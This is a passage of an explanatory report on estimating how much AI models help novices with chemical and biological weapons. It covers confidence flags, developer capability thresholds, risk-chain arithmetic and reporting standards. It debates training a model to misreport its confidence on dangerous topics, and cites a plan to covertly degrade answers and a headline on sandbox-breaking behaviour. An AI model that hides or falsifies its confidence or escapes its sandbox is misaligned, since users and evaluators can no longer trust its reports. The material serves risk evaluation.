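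Before the trial starts, the evaluator should publish the success criterion, the rule for placing flags and the planned comparisons. The results should include each group's success rate, and the ratios and differences between groups with their intervals. They should also include the number of checks people used and the share of wrong steps they found. If flags help people find more errors but don't raise completion, the evaluator can use these records to tell whether the remaining failures came from unchecked steps or from mistakes in the physical work.

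## Using the estimate in a decision about risk

AI developers decide how to respond to evidence about uplift by comparing it with a capability threshold, which describes what a model must be able to do before the developer has to add safeguards or hold back a release. The main thresholds for weapons are qualitative, so somebody has to judge whether a rise in end-to-end success from, say, 15 to 35 per cent counts as "significant" help.

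### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit.

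Anthropic finds it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 meets CB-1 but treats it as if it does. That triggers safeguards, including classifiers that screen requests as they arrive and security against theft of the model. With these in place, Anthropic rates the remaining risk as low but not negligible. Evidence that confidence flags help novices would not change the CB-1 classification, but it would affect how much harm to expect if the safeguards failed.

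An earlier version of CB-2, summarised in *CB Threat Models*, covered models that could significantly help actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and it required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the newer wording is about substituting for specialists, and Anthropic called the change a clarification.

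The difference between helping a team and substituting for its specialist matters for an uplift estimate. Help is a matter of degree, so any benefit from flags counts towards it. Flags count towards substitution only if they let a team manage without the specialist, because substitution is closer to all or nothing. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors but fell short of CB-2, though it described this judgement as much less clear than for earlier models.

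### Why Mythos 5.1 stayed below CB-2

Mythos 5.1 might have seemed more dangerous if Anthropic had relied on automated tests alone. The model scored above Anthropic's threshold for a notable result on both long virology tasks, and it scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts average 0.22. Anthropic considers such tests necessary but not sufficient, and it gave great weight to what people found when they worked with the model. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the score for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

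Anthropic gave four reasons for its decision: weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. Good confidence flags would weaken the last two reasons. A model that marked its own doubtful steps would be better calibrated, and a user without much expertise would know which steps to ask an expert about.

However, Anthropic uses "calibration" more broadly than statisticians do. It applies the term to the model's habit of giving estimates without hedging, which is a matter of confidence, but also to misjudging how specific a protocol should be and to producing plans that ignore limits on space or staff. A model could attach accurate percentages to all its steps and still have the last two faults.

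Poor calibration has been a reason for reassurance all year. *CB Threat Models* lists it among Anthropic's reasons for keeping Claude Mythos Preview below CB-2 in April. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 decision, Anthropic also kept Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because several of the disqualifying weaknesses had not improved, according to that model's *System Card*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which again found poor calibration, this time in judging how novel an idea is and which technical details matter. No plan in that exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.

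This weakness may not last. Finlay and colleagues greatly improved the calibration of a small model's stated confidence on mathematics problems, with almost no loss of accuracy. Developers also have commercial reasons to fix it, since scientists and programmers want to know which parts of an answer to doubt. Better calibration alone might not take a model over the CB-2 threshold, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 still had gaps in ideas and knowledge even when people worked hard to get more out of it. But better calibration would weaken the case for classifying the model below the threshold.

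A developer that treats a model's poor calibration as reassuring should therefore measure calibration with every release. On harmless protocols, it could report the share of wrong steps among the five the model rates lowest in confidence, and how many errors novices fix with and without those confidence ratings. Expert impressions can't show whether calibration improved between April and November.

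The developer should also say in advance what result would remove calibration from its list of reasons. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have triggered the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. One of those levels could be based on a model's measured ability to identify its own wrong steps.

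### The objection to small panels

The outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 mentioned earlier also concluded that the model probably falls short of CB-2. Its main objection was that Anthropic's decision depends too heavily on the subjective opinions of a few experts.

A calculation supports the objection. If one expert in four would rate a model as equal to a world leader, a panel of ten would include no such expert only 6 per cent of the time, but a panel of three would include none 42 per cent of the time. Only three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, so the lack of a top score from them is weak evidence that no chemist would give one.

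The assessors also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. They estimated that human participants had between two and ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model. They recommended larger panels, new automated tests aimed at real bottlenecks, and independent checks of the evidence. Larger panels would make the average rating more precise, but measuring how much the experts miss would require planting errors for them to find.

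### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document explaining how its practices fit California and European Union law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

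*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold for biological and chemical risk leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. An estimate of end-to-end success is hard to use without knowing what share the threshold requires. If a model raises novices' success from 5 to 20 per cent, readers could disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold, because four in five novices still fail.

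Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for CBRN weapons when it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. A success rate can be used directly to estimate expected harm, though someone must still decide how much harm is severe. The company also sets lower alert thresholds, so it should have warning before a model reaches the critical level.

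When evidence is uncertain, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber capability, then announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a newer model. Anthropic applies a similar rule to CB-1. For CB-2, it reached a negative conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but still gave the model wider biology safeguards than it had given weaker models. An evaluator should say whether an estimate shows that a model is probably safe or only fails to show that it is dangerous.

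### Multiplying probabilities along a path to harm

A success rate for one protocol covers only part of a path to harm. Someone must first want to cause harm, then obtain what they need, do the work and use the result. Risk-chain models assign a probability to each stage and multiply these probabilities.

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published a simple model of this kind in 2020. An actor must pass a number of steps, and the chance of passing each one rises with the actor's power, meaning resources and skill. Powerful actors are rare, so far more weak actors try. Even so, whoever completes a long chain of steps is likely to be powerful, and only when the chain is short is success more likely to come from a weak actor.

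Suppose that 10,000 weak actors each pass a step half of the time, while ten strong ones pass a step 95 per cent of the time. Over 20 steps, the expected number of successes is about 0.01 among the weak actors and 3.6 among the strong. Over five steps, the numbers are about 312 and 8. The weak actors have more expected successes than the strong when the chain has ten steps or fewer. An AI system that reliably takes over some of the steps shortens the chain for a weak actor, so a large change in who poses the risk could be missed if uplift is averaged over all actors.

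Newer models use evidence about AI to estimate the stages. In their study of network attacks, Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm from a success. Human experts and language models acting as experts judged how a given benchmark score would change these quantities. The researchers then ran many simulations with values drawn from the estimates to get a range of results instead of a single figure. The conversion from a benchmark score to a real success rate is the weak point because it depends on opinion.

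To include checking in such a model, an evaluator replaces each step's success rate with its rate after repair, using the repair formula given earlier. Confidence flags help users notice a larger share of the errors on flagged steps. Suppose a path has three stages. The first succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the second is the mixed chain of 15 easy and five hard steps, and the third succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

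| Checks in the middle stage | Middle stage succeeds | Whole path succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Five random steps | 22.6% | 2.7% |
| Five steps, flags of realistic quality | 35 to 52% | 4.2 to 6.2% |
| The five hard steps | 66.5% | 8.0% |

Well-aimed checks make the whole path 4.6 times as likely to succeed, but 92 per cent of attempts still fail. The evaluator would count the benefit of checking twice by applying this adjustment to a success rate that already includes it, such as one from a laboratory trial or from experts who assumed that attackers would test their work.

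Flagging doubtful steps can also change the other quantities in the risk model. Someone who learns that a plan rests on several doubtful steps may give up, which would reduce the number of attempts. With answers from an overconfident AI model, the same person might have continued and failed.

### When stages are not independent

Multiplying the average rates for each stage treats the stages as independent, which can make the estimate too low or too high. It is too low if the same groups tend to do well at every stage, as in the earlier example of better and weaker users. Sandberg and Nelson's model allows for this because an actor's power affects every step.

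The estimate is too high if the stages compete for a scarce resource. Suppose a group passes a stage 60 per cent of the time with its only specialist working on it and 20 per cent of the time without. An evaluator who studies each stage separately, with the specialist present, would calculate a 36 per cent chance of passing two stages. If the specialist has time for only one, the chance is 12 per cent.

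The number of checks a user can make is also limited. If a user can ask an expert only five questions in total, a model that allows five checks at each of three stages wrongly gives the user 15. The evaluator should set one limit for the whole path and let the user use those checks on the flagged steps.

### What a report should contain

Other people can judge an estimate only if they know how the evaluator made it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat, how the test works, how evaluators got the model to perform, the model's results, the comparison with people, and the interpretation. A reader gives the developer's report full, half or no credit on each criterion, based only on what the report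 contains. A high score means the reporting is thorough, but the test could still be poor or the model dangerous.

The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and includes only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. An estimate for a long chain needs some additions:

| Required by STREAM | Addition for a long chain |
|---|---|
| Number of test items or subtasks | Where each step ends, and which mistakes count as critical failures |
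| Who the human comparison group were and how they worked | Whether they had the same checking budget as the AI group |
| How evaluators prompted the model, and which safeguards were active | Where the confidence scores came from, and what expert help users could get |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | The interval for end-to-end success as well as for single steps |
| Results under alternative test conditions | Success with no checks, random checks, flagged checks and ideally placed checks |
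| Results that would overturn the conclusion | How good the flags would have to be to change the decision |

The most useful addition to the estimate is the range from no checks to ideally placed checks. Measuring the quality of the flags is worthwhile only if the decision would change somewhere within that range.

McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out. In one of their examples, a score below 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting rules out expert-level skill. The test is probably much easier than helping with real work, so a model that fails it is unlikely to manage that work.

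That reasoning fails for many end-to-end tests. Completing a long protocol with nobody checking any step is harder for a model than working with a user who can check five steps, so a low score on the test doesn't rule out success with such a user. But the test may be easier than real work in other ways, such as leaving out the physical steps. The evaluator has to say which effect is larger before calling a low score reassuring.

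### Publishing which steps fail

Readers could best judge an estimate if the developer published the success rate for every named step. For a hazardous protocol, a malicious user could also use that list to see exactly which steps to check, even if the model's own confidence flags were useless. The list would work like a perfect set of flags, which raised success in the mixed chain by 44 percentage points over random checks.

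A developer can provide much of the useful information without naming the steps. It can publish the number of steps, their success rates in no particular order, the share of errors that users noticed, and the share that fell among the lowest-rated steps. Readers can use these figures to judge how much a few well-aimed checks would matter. If a chain is so short or well known that an expert could match the rates to the steps, the developer should publish only the overall range.

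McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of public reports and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. That body would then add a statement to the report about what it saw. Without such a statement, a redaction can hide weak evidence as easily as dangerous information. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the tobacco industry's flawed research as reasons not to rely on a company's word.

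The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is redacted and includes a section on the scope of the redactions. For Mythos 5.1, the outside assessors complained that Anthropic had disclosed no independent review of the chemical and biological evidence. They suggested that a third party with access to all the unpublished data could at least state its own conclusion about the risk, which would reveal no protocol steps.

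### The dispute over honest confidence

Flagging uncertain steps could help a malicious user, but it also helps protect other users. A pharmacist who sees a dose flagged as uncertain can look it up, and a biologist can test a doubtful step before using up a month's samples. The study of medical questions by Villavicencio and colleagues showed that flags don't always have this effect, but false certainty gives people no reason to check.

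One option is to keep the model's stated confidence accurate and restrict hazardous requests as a whole. If the model doesn't write the protocol, there are no steps to flag. Anthropic does this by releasing the same model in two forms. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public form, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the less restricted form. An evaluator who wants to know how much flags help an unvetted user should also test the older model's flags, since that user will often get answers from the older model.

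Restricting whole requests also blocks harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the two models' safeguards equally robust. These figures suggest that restrictions can become more precise, but they don't show how many of the remaining blocks stop legitimate research.

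Another way is to limit detail by domain. In a sensitive field, a model could explain general principles and give an honest opinion of the evidence, but decline to write a full protocol or rank its steps by how doubtful they are. Saying that a whole plan would probably fail gives little help with repairing it and might discourage the attempt. But vaccine researchers may need the details the model withholds, so this approach also depends on access for vetted users.

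The developer could also accept the added risk and give honest confidence everywhere. That is reasonable for most medicine, science and programming, where many people benefit and a malicious user gains little. It is much harder to defend where one success could kill a great many people, even if confidence flags raise the chance of success only slightly.

A more drastic idea is to make the model's confidence uninformative on dangerous topics. This would harm legitimate users, because much of the same biology serves both medicine and weapons. In the mixed chain, replacing flags of realistic quality with random ones would cut an honest researcher's success rate from 35–52 per cent to about 23 per cent. If the false confidence looked real, it would be worse than none, because researchers would use their checks on the wrong steps. Training a model to misreport its doubts in one field might also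 make it less honest in others.

Users may also stop trusting a model if they learn that it misleads them on purpose. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a related episode from June 2026, when Anthropic planned to weaken some answers about AI development without telling users. After criticism, Anthropic replaced the plan within 48 hours with a visible switch to another model. A legitimate user who unknowingly receives a degraded answer may act on it instead of looking elsewhere, as they could after a visible refusal.

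Deliberate degradation would weaken evaluation as well. Testers who found poor calibration could no longer tell whether the model lacked a signal of its own mistakes or had been trained not to show it. If they assumed the model lacked the signal, they would underestimate the risk, because further training might bring it back. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep an undegraded version for testing and base the risk decision on that version's confidence.
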